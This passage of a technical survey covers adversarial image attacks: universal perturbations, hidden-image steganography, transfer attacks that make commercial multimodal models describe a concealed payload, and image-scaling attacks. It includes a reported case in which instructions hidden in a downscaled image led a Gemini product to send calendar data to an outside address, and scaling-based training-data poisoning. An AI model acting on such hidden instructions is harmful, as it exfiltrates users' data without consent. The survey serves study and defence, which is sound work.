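| 20 | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

At bandwidth 12, the label matched the fine detail in 34.3% of hybrids and the coarse shapes in 0.2%, but the comparison is not quite fair because VGG19 recognised only 3% of the coarse pictures even when they were shown alone. Bandwidth 24 is a better test because the two halves were almost equally recognisable separately. The label still followed the fine detail about 18 times as often as the coarse shapes. In most hybrids, though, the label matched neither photograph, including about 65% of those at bandwidth 12.

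Zhang and colleagues also filtered the universal perturbations. Removing the low frequencies up to bandwidth 60 made the pattern much harder to see and reduced its success on VGG19 only from 94.4% to 90.1%. Forcing it to be smooth weakened it considerably. Covers with a lot of fine detail were harder to override, so the perturbations do not work on every cover. At the sixth convolution layer, the perturbed image's similarity to its cover was about 0.9 for detailed covers and about 0 for plain ones. A "red panda" perturbation succeeded on every picture in the most vulnerable classes, which tend to show smooth objects such as white washbasins, but on only about 40% in classes with repetitive detail such as peacocks' feathers.

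They conclude that universal perturbations that fool a classifier on most images are strictly high-frequency. Perturbations made for a single image can also be low-frequency. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that these perturbations had relatively more high-frequency content than photographs when computed on an ordinarily trained network, but shifted towards low frequencies on a network trained to resist attacks. They also found that ordinary networks were sensitive to added waves of almost every frequency except the very lowest, and they expected a deliberate search for low-frequency attacks to succeed easily. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already reported attacks that change only the low frequencies.

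*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared perturbations restricted to frequency bands of equal size. Low-frequency perturbations were more effective than those restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and against defended networks they were often more effective than unrestricted ones. But they were visible at a budget of 16/255, which makes them less useful for hiding anything.

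This disagreement is partly about where "low" frequency ends. One of Sharma and colleagues' low bands reaches about 64 waves across the picture, and their narrowest reaches about 16. In the hybrid test at bandwidth 12, anything above six waves counts as fine detail. Zhang and colleagues also say their claim is compatible with Yin's because theirs covers only universal perturbations, which seems right.

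Frequency may not be the main cause of the vulnerability. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied convolutional networks, the family that includes VGG19 and applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Networks trained to resemble activity in the human visual system were more robust, and they also relied more on low frequencies and on a middle band that people need for recognising objects. But training networks directly to rely on the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training for low frequencies produced only modest gains, despite a much larger change in what the networks relied on. This is good evidence that frequency is more a by-product than the main cause for single-image attacks, but the study leaves the question open for universal ones.

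### Vision transformers

The frequency account came from work on convolutional networks, and vision transformers process images differently. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises arguments from earlier work that a transformer's main operation, mixing information between patches, weakens high frequencies further with each layer. If so, a perturbation made of fine detail should have less influence on a transformer.

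Universal perturbations work on transformers. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, computed them with a budget of 10/255 and reported success rates of 93.9% and 84.8% on two transformers, against 87.1% to 93.7% on four convolutional networks. Perturbations computed on the convolutional networks succeeded on the transformers only 11.6% to 13.5% of the time. If those rates count every wrong answer, as rates elsewhere in the paper do, they overstate the attack's effect, because the transformers mislabelled 9% to 11% of the same pictures without any perturbation. The larger transformer had the smoothest-looking perturbation, and filtering tests showed that transformers relied more on low frequencies than the convolutional networks did.

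In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of each frequency range more directly. They passed natural and attacked pictures through the same blurring filter and gradually let higher frequencies back in. Convolutional networks classified both kinds of picture with almost identical accuracy when only low frequencies were present, and a gap opened as middle and high frequencies returned. Three transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, so the attack on them worked partly through coarse structure. The pictures were at most 64 pixels square, which leaves much less room for fine detail than an ImageNet photograph has.

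Results on larger images support the same conclusion. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on an ordinarily trained transformer used high frequencies less on ImageNet than on small images, and relied strongly on middle frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that low-frequency attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency attacks 82%, at a budget of 8/255. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes single-image perturbations with most of their energy near the lowest frequencies.

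The simple rule that networks respond to fine detail and people to coarse shapes therefore does not carry over to transformers. However, these newer tests all used perturbations made for single images. Benz and colleagues observed smooth patterns in universal perturbations for transformers, which is suggestive, but a visual impression is much weaker evidence than the filtering experiments on VGG19.

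### Universal deep hiding

A universal perturbation can also carry a complete picture if a second network learns to read it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *UDH*, call this universal deep hiding. A hiding network receives only the payload image, which they call the secret, and turns it into a faint pattern. Adding that pattern to any cover gives the perturbed image, and a trained decoder recovers the secret from it. The two networks train together to minimise

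$$\|r\| + \beta\,\|s' - s\|,$$

where $r$ is the pattern, $s$ the secret, $s'$ the recovered version and $\beta = 0.75$. The first term keeps the change to the cover small and the second makes the recovery accurate. Because the researchers pair secrets with random covers during training, the pattern has to survive whatever photograph lies under it.

On pictures 128 pixels square, the cover changed by an average of 2.35 levels out of 255, and the recovered secret differed from the original by 3.56. An older design, in which the hiding network also receives the cover as input, scored about the same. The decoder's error fell to 1.98 when it was given the pattern without a cover, so the cover does act as noise here. Unlike a "sea lion" perturbation, the pattern identifies a specific picture, not just a category. But the training doesn't involve a classifier, so an ordinary one may well still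 label the image by its cover.

Frequency explains how this system works better than it explains attacks on classifiers. The hiding network turns even smooth areas of the secret into fine, repetitive texture, and the decoder learns to ignore the broad shapes of the cover. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced this encoding by dimming the secret to a tenth of its strength, and trained only the decoder. It recovered the secret reasonably well without a cover, but failed when the secret was added to one.

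Zhang and colleagues' method handles fine detail added to the cover worse than the older design, which can adapt to each cover, but it handles smooth changes better. When they added random noise of up to 50 levels to the cover, the error in the recovered secret was 52.3, against 5.9 for the older design. When they shifted the brightness of the whole perturbed image by 50 levels, the error stayed at 3.5, while the older design's rose to 32.4. The hidden pattern is not strictly secret, since a network trained to look for hidden content detected it.

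In *Universal Perturbation-based Secret Key-Controlled Data Hiding*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) hid the badges of two universities in one universal perturbation, with a different key to recover each. They optimised the perturbation and the decoder together for those two badges. The decoder could therefore have stored much of the badges in its own weights and used the key to choose between them. This makes accurate recovery weaker evidence that the perturbation contains the pictures than it is for universal deep hiding, which recovers secrets that were not in its training set.

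### Fooling a classifier and carrying a secret

Zhang and colleagues also trained a single perturbation to both hide a secret image and fool a classifier. They kept the hiding network and the decoder and added a third loss term that favors perturbations that make a chosen classifier mislabel the cover. With a budget of 10/255, the perturbation fooled five networks on 85.0% to 95.8% of covers, about as often as an ordinary universal perturbation. However, the average error in the recovered secret rose from about 3.5 levels to between 8.9 and 14.2.

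The decoder recovers the secret image, but the classifier's wrong answer need not have anything to do with that image. The third term of the loss contains only the cover's true label $y$ and pushes the classifier's answer away from that label. The secret's label appears nowhere in the loss. In the example shown, the classifier answers "spider web" for a picture labelled "military uniform". Park and colleagues note that untargeted universal perturbations generally push most pictures towards one common class, so the new label may be the one that is easiest to reach on that network.

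The combined perturbation therefore achieves both recovery and an untargeted attack, but it doesn't meet the second condition for decoupling, which is that the model gives the same output as it would for the payload. Zhang and colleagues did not include a term that rewarded the secret's own label, which would connect the two effects. If the secret were a photograph of Max, the decoder could return a recognisable Max while the classifier labelled the image "spider web".

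## Making multimodal models describe the payload image

A multimodal language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, takes a picture with a written request and answers in sentences instead of choosing a label, so an attacker can try to make it write a whole description of the payload image. If a photograph of a car carries a picture of Max the dog as its payload, the attack succeeds when a model asked to describe the photograph writes about a dog.

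Two descriptions of the same photograph rarely match word for word, so the second condition for decoupling needs a looser test here. The condition requires comparing the model's description of the perturbed image with its own description of the payload, so researchers usually ask the model for both and have another language model rate how similar they are. The result then depends on how similar the descriptions must be to count as a match.

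Attackers targeting commercial models have to craft perturbations on surrogate models and rely on them to transfer. Researchers can measure a feature match only on the surrogates, so the only evidence from the commercial models is the descriptions they output.

### Why a perturbation can transfer to a secret model

Most multimodal models first use an image encoder to turn the picture into feature vectors. A language model then processes these vectors together with the text of the request. If the encoder produced exactly the same vectors for the perturbed image as for the payload, the language model would receive no information about the cover. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many multimodal models use ready-made encoders such as CLIP, and so may inherit their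 weaknesses.

A comparison in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the attack takes effect before the language model starts reasoning. On three commercial models, extended reasoning made little difference to the attack's success rate, which went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

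The encoders inside these products are unpublished, and a perturbation computed on one open encoder transfers badly. Yuan and colleagues succeeded on an average of 14% of 100 pairs across the same three models when they used one version of CLIP as the surrogate, and 60% when they used three. The 14% is consistent with Yang and Zhou's weak single-model results. Many perturbations can move one encoder's vector to the payload's, and most probably exploit quirks of that encoder. A perturbation that has to work on several encoders must rely more on what they have in common. Universal perturbations are similar, but they average over covers instead of models.

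With $f_m$ for the $m$-th of $M$ surrogate encoders and $D_m$ for a measure of distance between its outputs, the problem is

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x'),\, f_m(p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

With a single encoder and squared distance, this is the feature-matching objective of Sabour and colleagues.

However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) show in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that ten encoders concentrate on quite different regions of the same image. Their method covers up parts of a picture, measures how a multimodal model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation where the model seems most susceptible. They report success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they probe only an open model, and up to 97% when they probe the commercial model itself. Both figures are best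 cases, so the four-point gap doesn't reliably show how much direct probing helps.

### From one vector to crops and patches

An early attack on multimodal models, AttackVLM (2023), matched one overall feature vector per image. It worked on open models of the time, but when Yuan and colleagues tried it on six recent commercial models, it succeeded on at most one pair in 100. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes weak transfer to matching only an encoder's final layer, which fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

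*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack. At each step, the attack crops a random region from the perturbed image and another from the payload, then adjusts the perturbation so that several surrogate models produce more similar vectors for the two crops. Its success rate exceeded 90% on models such as GPT-4o.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's steps were poorly coordinated. A vision transformer divides its input along a fixed grid, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Even when two crops overlapped by 60%, the cosine similarity between their gradients was below 0.1. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of $K$ crops at each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from one crop and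 $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the crop-specific parts, the variance of the average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

Averaging the gradients from ten uncorrelated crops cuts the variance to a tenth and leaves the direction they share unchanged. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose from nearly zero to about 0.2, which is still low.

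Cropping the payload, however, moves the target, so M-Attack-V2 alters the payload only mildly and adds a few images with similar content as extra targets. The perturbation then targets a small group of pictures, as with the averaged face vectors of Rozsa and colleagues, so it is less clear what the payload is. Yuan and colleagues left out the extra images in their own comparisons so that every method had a single payload.

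An encoder also produces a vector for each patch. FOA-Attack, an earlier method from Jia and colleagues, groups these patch vectors into clusters and matches the cluster averages of the perturbed image to those of the payload. It pairs them by optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to assign one set of items to another. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between cluster $i$ of the perturbed image and cluster $j$ of the payload, and there are $K$ clusters on each side, the assignment $P$ solves

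$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}),$$

with every row and column of $P$ adding up to $1/K$. This rule forces each cluster to find partners, so a stretch of road behind the car might end up matched to part of the dog. The group's 2026 method, IAU-FOA, relaxes the rule for clusters that have no good counterpart.

At each optimisation step, IAU-FOA also makes five copies of the perturbed image, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original, shifts the colour balance of each at random, and averages the gradients. This favours perturbations that depend less on exact pixel values and survive changes that a commercial service might make to the picture.

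Jia and colleagues compared these methods on the same 1,000 pairs, with the same five surrogates and a budget of 16/255. They also included MPCAttack, which combines features from encoders trained in different ways. The table shows average success on six commercial models and on five newer ones:

| Method | Main addition | Six models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Random crops | 34.8% | not tested |
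| FOA-Attack | Clustered patches | 39.7% | not tested |
| M-Attack-V2 | Averaging over crops | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | Features from differently trained encoders | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | Relaxed patch matching, brightness and colour changes | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The methods differ in several ways at once, so the gaps between them don't show how much each addition contributes. To measure that, the researchers removed one component of IAU-FOA at a time, using 100 pairs per model. The full method had a success rate of 85.5%. Removing the brightness and colour changes, probably the simplest idea, lowered it the most, to 67.5%. The rate was 69.2% without patch matching, 80.0% with equal weights for all surrogates, and 81.2% with the strict assignment rule.

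They also prove that, under certain conditions, matching patches by optimal transport works better on an unseen model than matching every patch cluster to every other. One condition is that bringing corresponding patches together on the surrogate also moves the unseen model towards the payload. This condition comes close to assuming that the attack transfers, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that it holds for any commercial model.

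### Success on commercial models

For the main test, Jia and colleagues used 1,000 photographs as covers, resized them to 224 by 224 pixels, and paired them with payloads drawn at random from MSCOCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. Each commercial model described the perturbed image and the payload in at most 25 words. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as success.

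| Company | First six models | Newer models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6%; 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

The drop in the average success rate from 75.0% to 66.7% exaggerates how much the newer models improved, because three of the five are versions of GPT-5.6. If each company counts equally, the newer average is 71.9%. The success rate fell on OpenAI's models, fell somewhat on Anthropic's, and rose slightly on Google's. The newer models are also a fairer test, because the researchers chose several settings by comparing success rates on the first six models, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

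Accidental matches can't explain these results. One of the weakest earlier methods, tested on the same pairs with the same judge, succeeded 0.1% of the time, so descriptions of unrelated pictures hardly ever passed. The measurements also seem repeatable. Yuan and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 separately and found success rates of 37.9% on GPT-5.4 and 62.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the 38.3% and 63.0% that Jia and colleagues found.

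Results from Zhao and colleagues show that the weakness persisted in even later models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 40%, 40% and 85% for the original M-Attack. The 97% is not comparable with the 75.6% for Claude Opus 5, because these tests used 100 pairs, a different set of surrogates and the extra target images.

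### Six attempts to clean the image

Jia and colleagues also processed the perturbed images in six ways before passing them to the first six commercial models:

| Processing | Mean success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Reducing colour depth to 4 bits | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation, which smooths small fluctuations | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned compression model | 61.8% |
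| Median filter over 3-by-3-pixel squares | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations | 58.7% |
| **Average of the six defences** | **68.8%** |

The 85.5% comes from 100 pairs per model and is about ten points higher than the same models' result on 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set, so its pairs were apparently easier for every method. The drop from 85.5% to 68.8% is more informative than either figure alone.

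None of the defences brought the attack's success rate below half. Reducing colour depth to four bits lowered it by less than eight points, even though that leaves only 16 levels per colour. Neighbouring levels are then 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, slightly more than the largest change the attacker may make.

Blurring was much more effective in tests by Yuan and colleagues. A very light Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, cut their attack's success from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, and from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. JPEG compression had little effect, and trimming the image's edges did not reduce success. The blur results suggest that the attack still depends heavily on fine detail, even though the method filters fine detail out of the gradient at each step. Yuan and colleagues expected this filtering to help the attack survive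 such processing. Jia and colleagues did not test this kind of blur, so IAU-FOA might be vulnerable to it too.

The score compares the model's description only with the payload's, so a description that fits neither the payload nor the cover also counts as a failed attack.

### One perturbation for any cover

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each pair of images. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Make Anything Match Your Target*, computed one perturbation per payload and added it to cover images that had not been used to optimise it. Their payload is a particular photograph, whereas the universal perturbations that produced "sea lion" or "red panda" targeted a label.

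They used 100 payloads. For each, they optimised the perturbation on 20 covers and tested it on 30 others, with a budget of 16/255. A description counted as a match if its similarity to the payload's was above 0.3, which is easier to reach than the 0.5 in Jia and colleagues' tests. The table compares the results on unseen covers with those of an ordinary targeted universal perturbation:

| Model | Earlier universal method | Lu and colleagues | Gain in points |
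|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 61.7% | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 36.8% | 56.7% | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.7% | 15.9% | 7.2 |

Perturbations made for a single cover image rarely worked on others. With GPT-4o, FOA-Attack succeeded on 93.0% of the covers its perturbations were made for and on 3.3% of new ones.

Much of the gain came from more stable targets and a better starting point. Lu and colleagues averaged over several crops of the payload, gave more weight to patches that could plausibly match it, and started from a perturbation already trained on many other payloads. Without that pretrained perturbation, the success rate on GPT-4o was 52.0%.

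Training on more covers made the perturbation generalize better but fit each cover less closely. As the number of training covers rose from 2 to 20, success on new covers with GPT-4o rose from 9.0% to 61.7%, while success on the training covers fell from 95.0% to 85.5%. Going from 10 to 20 covers still added 19 percentage points on new covers, so using more than 20 might help further.

The lower threshold makes the attack look more successful. On GPT-4o, 61.7% of the descriptions scored above 0.3, but the average score was only 0.27, so at most about 45% can have reached 0.5. At either threshold, the attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that doesn't mean newer versions of Claude resist such attacks. FOA-Attack, recomputed for each cover, reached only 18.0% on Sonnet 4.5 in these tests, while Yuan and colleagues measured 49.2% on Sonnet 4.6 with the stricter threshold.

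### What a matching description establishes

In Jia and colleagues' tests, the judge's instructions are to ignore fine details. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means "Same subject but different perspectives or missing details". So if the payload shows the dog Max on a sofa, a description of another dog in a park could well pass. A success at this level is weaker evidence than an identical label, because it depends on how broadly the judge interprets "same subject".

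Yuan and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold matters. For the same attack on 1,000 pairs, they counted the descriptions that scored above each of four values:

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

The attack mostly fails at a threshold of 0.9, where the descriptions mean nearly the same thing. This may be too strict, since two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph might not always reach it, and the researchers give no figure for that. A threshold of 0.7 seems a reasonable compromise, and it cuts the success rate on GPT-5.4 to about a quarter.

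The judge is also a language model, and in tests on GPT it comes from the same family as the model under attack. As a check, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick up to three main nouns from each payload's description, then searched for those nouns or their synonyms in the description of the perturbed image. At least one appeared in 73% of cases on GPT-5.4, 83% on Gemini 3 Flash and 92% on Claude Opus 4.6. All of them appeared in 20%, 21% and 28% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o still chooses the nouns, but the matching is mechanical. The results support the same conclusion, that descriptions of the perturbed image often mention the payload's subject but usually omit its details.

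Results for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, show why such tests need a control. Four weak attacks that succeeded at most 2% of the time on the other open models succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma, and many of those matches scored above 0.9. Gemma may have described many different pictures in much the same words, which would count as success even if the payload had no effect on the descriptions. Comparing its descriptions of the unaltered covers with those of the payloads would show whether this happened.

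None of this establishes that a commercial model responds to one particular payload photograph. Success rates pooled over random pairs can't show that. Swapping Max for another dog in a different setting would be a better test, since a 25-word description can include far more detail than a label.

### Visibility and image size

The budget of 16/255 is larger than the 10/255 that Sabour and colleagues mostly used and the 4/255 and 8/255 common in studies of classifiers. These attacks need the larger budget to succeed often. In a test by Yuan and colleagues on 100 pairs, the average success rate across three commercial models was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. They consider 32/255 far too large to go unnoticed.

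Neither Jia and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues asked people whether they could see the change or what they thought the picture showed. Lu and colleagues compare appearance using example images. Jia and colleagues measure image quality for only three examples. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the squared pixel changes, averaged 30.9 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.769. The cover may well stay easy to recognise while the perturbations are visible as grain or odd texture. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that people cannot see the payload image.

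Jia, Yuan and their colleagues also used covers only 224 pixels square, far smaller than an ordinary phone photograph. A larger picture gives the attacker more pixel values to change. But a commercial service may shrink the picture or divide it into sections before encoding it, and either step could disrupt the perturbation.

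## Payloads that appear only after the image is processed

In an image-scaling attack, the perturbed image looks like the cover at full size, but the software that shrinks it for the model turns it into a different picture, which is the payload. By contrast, shrinking an image can disrupt a perturbation computed to fool a multimodal model.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration. People saw sheep in a picture measuring 672 by 224 pixels. The classifier accepted only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so Caffe, the software that ran it, shrank the picture first. The shrunk picture showed a wolf, and the classifier answered "white wolf".

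### The smallest change that shrinks to the payload

Two years later, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned this into an optimisation problem that a program can solve for any pair of images. With $x$ for the cover, $r$ for the perturbation and $p$ for the payload at the model's input size, it is

$$\min_{r}\; \|r\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i \big|\mathrm{scale}(x + r)_i - p_i\big| \le \tau ,$$

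with every pixel value of $x + r$ between 0 and 255. The tolerance $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed between the shrunk image and the payload. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1% of the range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. The budget ε of the earlier attacks has no counterpart here. A single pixel of the cover may change from nearly white to nearly black, as long as the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible.

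The problem is much easier than feature matching because the usual ways of shrinking an image are linear. Each output value is a fixed weighted average of certain input values, so for an image $X$,

$$\mathrm{scale}(X) = L\,X\,R ,$$

where the matrices $L$ and $R$ hold the weights for the two directions. An attacker can recover the weights by shrinking a black test image with a white diagonal and reading off the result. The optimisation is then a convex quadratic problem, which standard solvers handle without the risk of getting stuck at a poor solution. Xiao and colleagues solved it one column or row at a time, which is faster and costs a little precision.

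### One pixel in sixteen

If a service shrinks pictures from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 with nearest-neighbour scaling, it copies one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and ignores the other 15. The model therefore receives only 50,176 of the original 802,816 pixels, or 6.25%. The attacker can write the payload into those pixels and leave the other 752,640 unchanged.

Take one block where the cover is an even light grey, with a value of 200, and the payload needs a dark 40. The attacker changes the one pixel that counts from 200 to 40, and the model receives exactly 40. A person who can't make out single pixels sees roughly the average of the block:

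$$\frac{15 \times 200 + 40}{16} = 190 .$$

So the person sees a light grey and the model receives a dark one.

Area scaling, which replaces each block with the average of all its pixels, would give the model 190 as well. To lower that average to 40, the attacker would have to reduce the block's total by 2,560 levels, for example by turning 12 pixels black, setting one to 40 and leaving three unchanged. The person would then see a dark block too. Averaging removes most of the opportunity for this attack because it makes the model's input close to what a person sees from a distance.

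### Why some resizing methods are vulnerable

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to the gaps between the pixels that a scaling method reads. Most methods compute each output pixel from a small window of input pixels, then move the window along by a step equal to the scaling ratio. If the window is narrower than the step, the pixels in between have no influence. With $\beta$ for the ratio and $\sigma$ for the width of the window, horizontally and vertically, the share $r$ of pixels that matter satisfies

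$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v} .$$

For common methods, this gives the following upper limits:

| Method | Window | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 × 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 2 × 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 4 × 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area scaling | grows with the ratio | 100% | 100% |

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues suggested bicubic scaling as a safer choice. The table shows that it helps only at modest scaling ratios, and the attacker can raise the ratio by using a larger cover image.

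The attacker can also exploit whole-number ratios between the original image's size and the scaled size. At these ratios, the window in TensorFlow lands on one pixel and gives its neighbours a weight of zero, so bilinear and bicubic scaling behave like nearest-neighbour scaling. OpenCV does the same when the ratio is an odd whole number. The software probably read only one column in three of the sheep picture, because Caffe uses OpenCV and the picture was exactly three times as wide as the classifier's input.

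Quiring and colleagues tested when people notice the payload by showing perturbed images to 36 participants, who picked what they could see from three classes: the cover's, the payload's and an unrelated one. An attack counted as successful only if the participant picked the cover's class alone. Most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow succeeded once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. Participants always spotted the payload when the attack targeted bilinear or bicubic scaling in Pillow, a third library. Pillow widens its windows as the ratio grows, so the attacker has to change far more of the picture.

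The researchers then designed two new attacks on area scaling, one spreading small changes over each block and the other rewriting as few pixels as possible. Both always made the model predict the payload's class, but they largely overwrote the cover, and parts of the payload were visible in every image. Choosing the cover that most resembled each payload did not solve the problem. Area scaling averages all the pixels in a block, so an attack can't change the output much without changing the block substantially.

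Area scaling leaves traces of the payload in the average (the 190 instead of 200), which sometimes lead the classifier to a wrong answer. Quiring and colleagues therefore also proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling method will read with the median of nearby pixels it won't read. In the example, the median of the 15 untouched pixels is 200, so the filter replaces the dark pixel with 200. With this filter, the classifier gave the cover's own label for at least 99.6% of the perturbed images. An attacker who knows about the filter has to change the neighbouring pixels as well, and changing even 20% of them left clear traces.

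### A correct answer to a different image

In an image-scaling attack, the classifier receives a picture of a wolf and correctly labels it "wolf". A person gives a different answer because they see a different image. In feature matching, the person and the classifier receive the same pixels but respond to them differently.

All three claims about the payload therefore hold. The shrunk image matches the payload to within the tolerance, so its label and feature vector match too, and anyone with the right scaling software can recover the payload without a trained decoder. If the attacker swaps Max for another dog of the same breed, the shrunk image shows the other dog.

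The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the input size, but nothing about the network. The same perturbed image should work on every classifier that resizes its input the same way, and making the network more robust doesn't help defend against it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combines scaling with perturbations that act on the network, so its attack also depends on the model.

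Cropping, blurring or rotating a picture before shrinking it can break the attack by shifting or mixing the few pixels that carry the payload. Extreme contrast between the payload and the cover can also make the attack visible. For example, a black payload leaves visible dots on a white cover. A person who sees only a thumbnail may see the payload if the thumbnail software shrinks the image the same way the classifier's software does.

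### Attacks on commercial services

Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can work out a service's input size and scaling method from its responses. They considered 100 sizes and six methods, or 600 combinations. Each test image hid four animals, each of which would appear under a different combination, so 150 queries were enough. They found working settings for image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent.

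They then hid a picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The three Chinese services gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer every time, and Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. This is strong evidence about the models' answers but weaker evidence of decoupling, because the photographs were 800 by 600 pixels, only two to four times the inferred input sizes. Quiring and colleagues' participants mostly stopped noticing the payload only above a ratio of 5.

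In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Newer models often accept pictures of many sizes, but the products built around them may still shrink large uploads to save computation, so the problem may remain.

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions when shrunk. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI assistant. In one demonstration, the model followed the hidden instructions and sent data from the user's calendar to an outside address without asking for confirmation.

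The payload in these attacks is a message for the model to act on, so the consequences can be much worse than a wrong label. The Trail of Bits demonstration relied on a setting that approved the model's actions automatically. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and did not test whether people notice the changes. Its results show that the weakness exists in real products, but not how reliably an attacker could use it.

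Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a service has to shrink an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. One of the Google interfaces displayed the full-size picture, which hid the difference. The firm considers it even more important to prevent text inside an image from triggering sensitive actions without the user's consent.

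### Detecting a hidden image

Area scaling stops an attack without revealing the attempt, which someone checking training images may want to know about. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used scaling to hide images in training photographs, such as a faint picture of a dog in photographs labelled "cat". A person checking the photographs would see only cats, but a network trained on the shrunk versions could learn to call that particular dog a cat.

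Xiao and colleagues proposed shrinking a suspicious image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. This blurs an ordinary photograph but turns a perturbed image into the payload. The comparison can use a histogram test, which counts how many pixels have each brightness, or a distance test, which measures how far the pixels of each brightness lie from the image's centre on average. Quiring and Rieck set the thresholds so that each test wrongly flagged 1% of untouched images. The histogram test caught 94.5% of the poisoned photographs, and the distance test caught 48.2%. They then adjusted the payload's brightness values to resemble the cover's before hiding it, which significantly lowered both detection rates and barely affected the poisoning.

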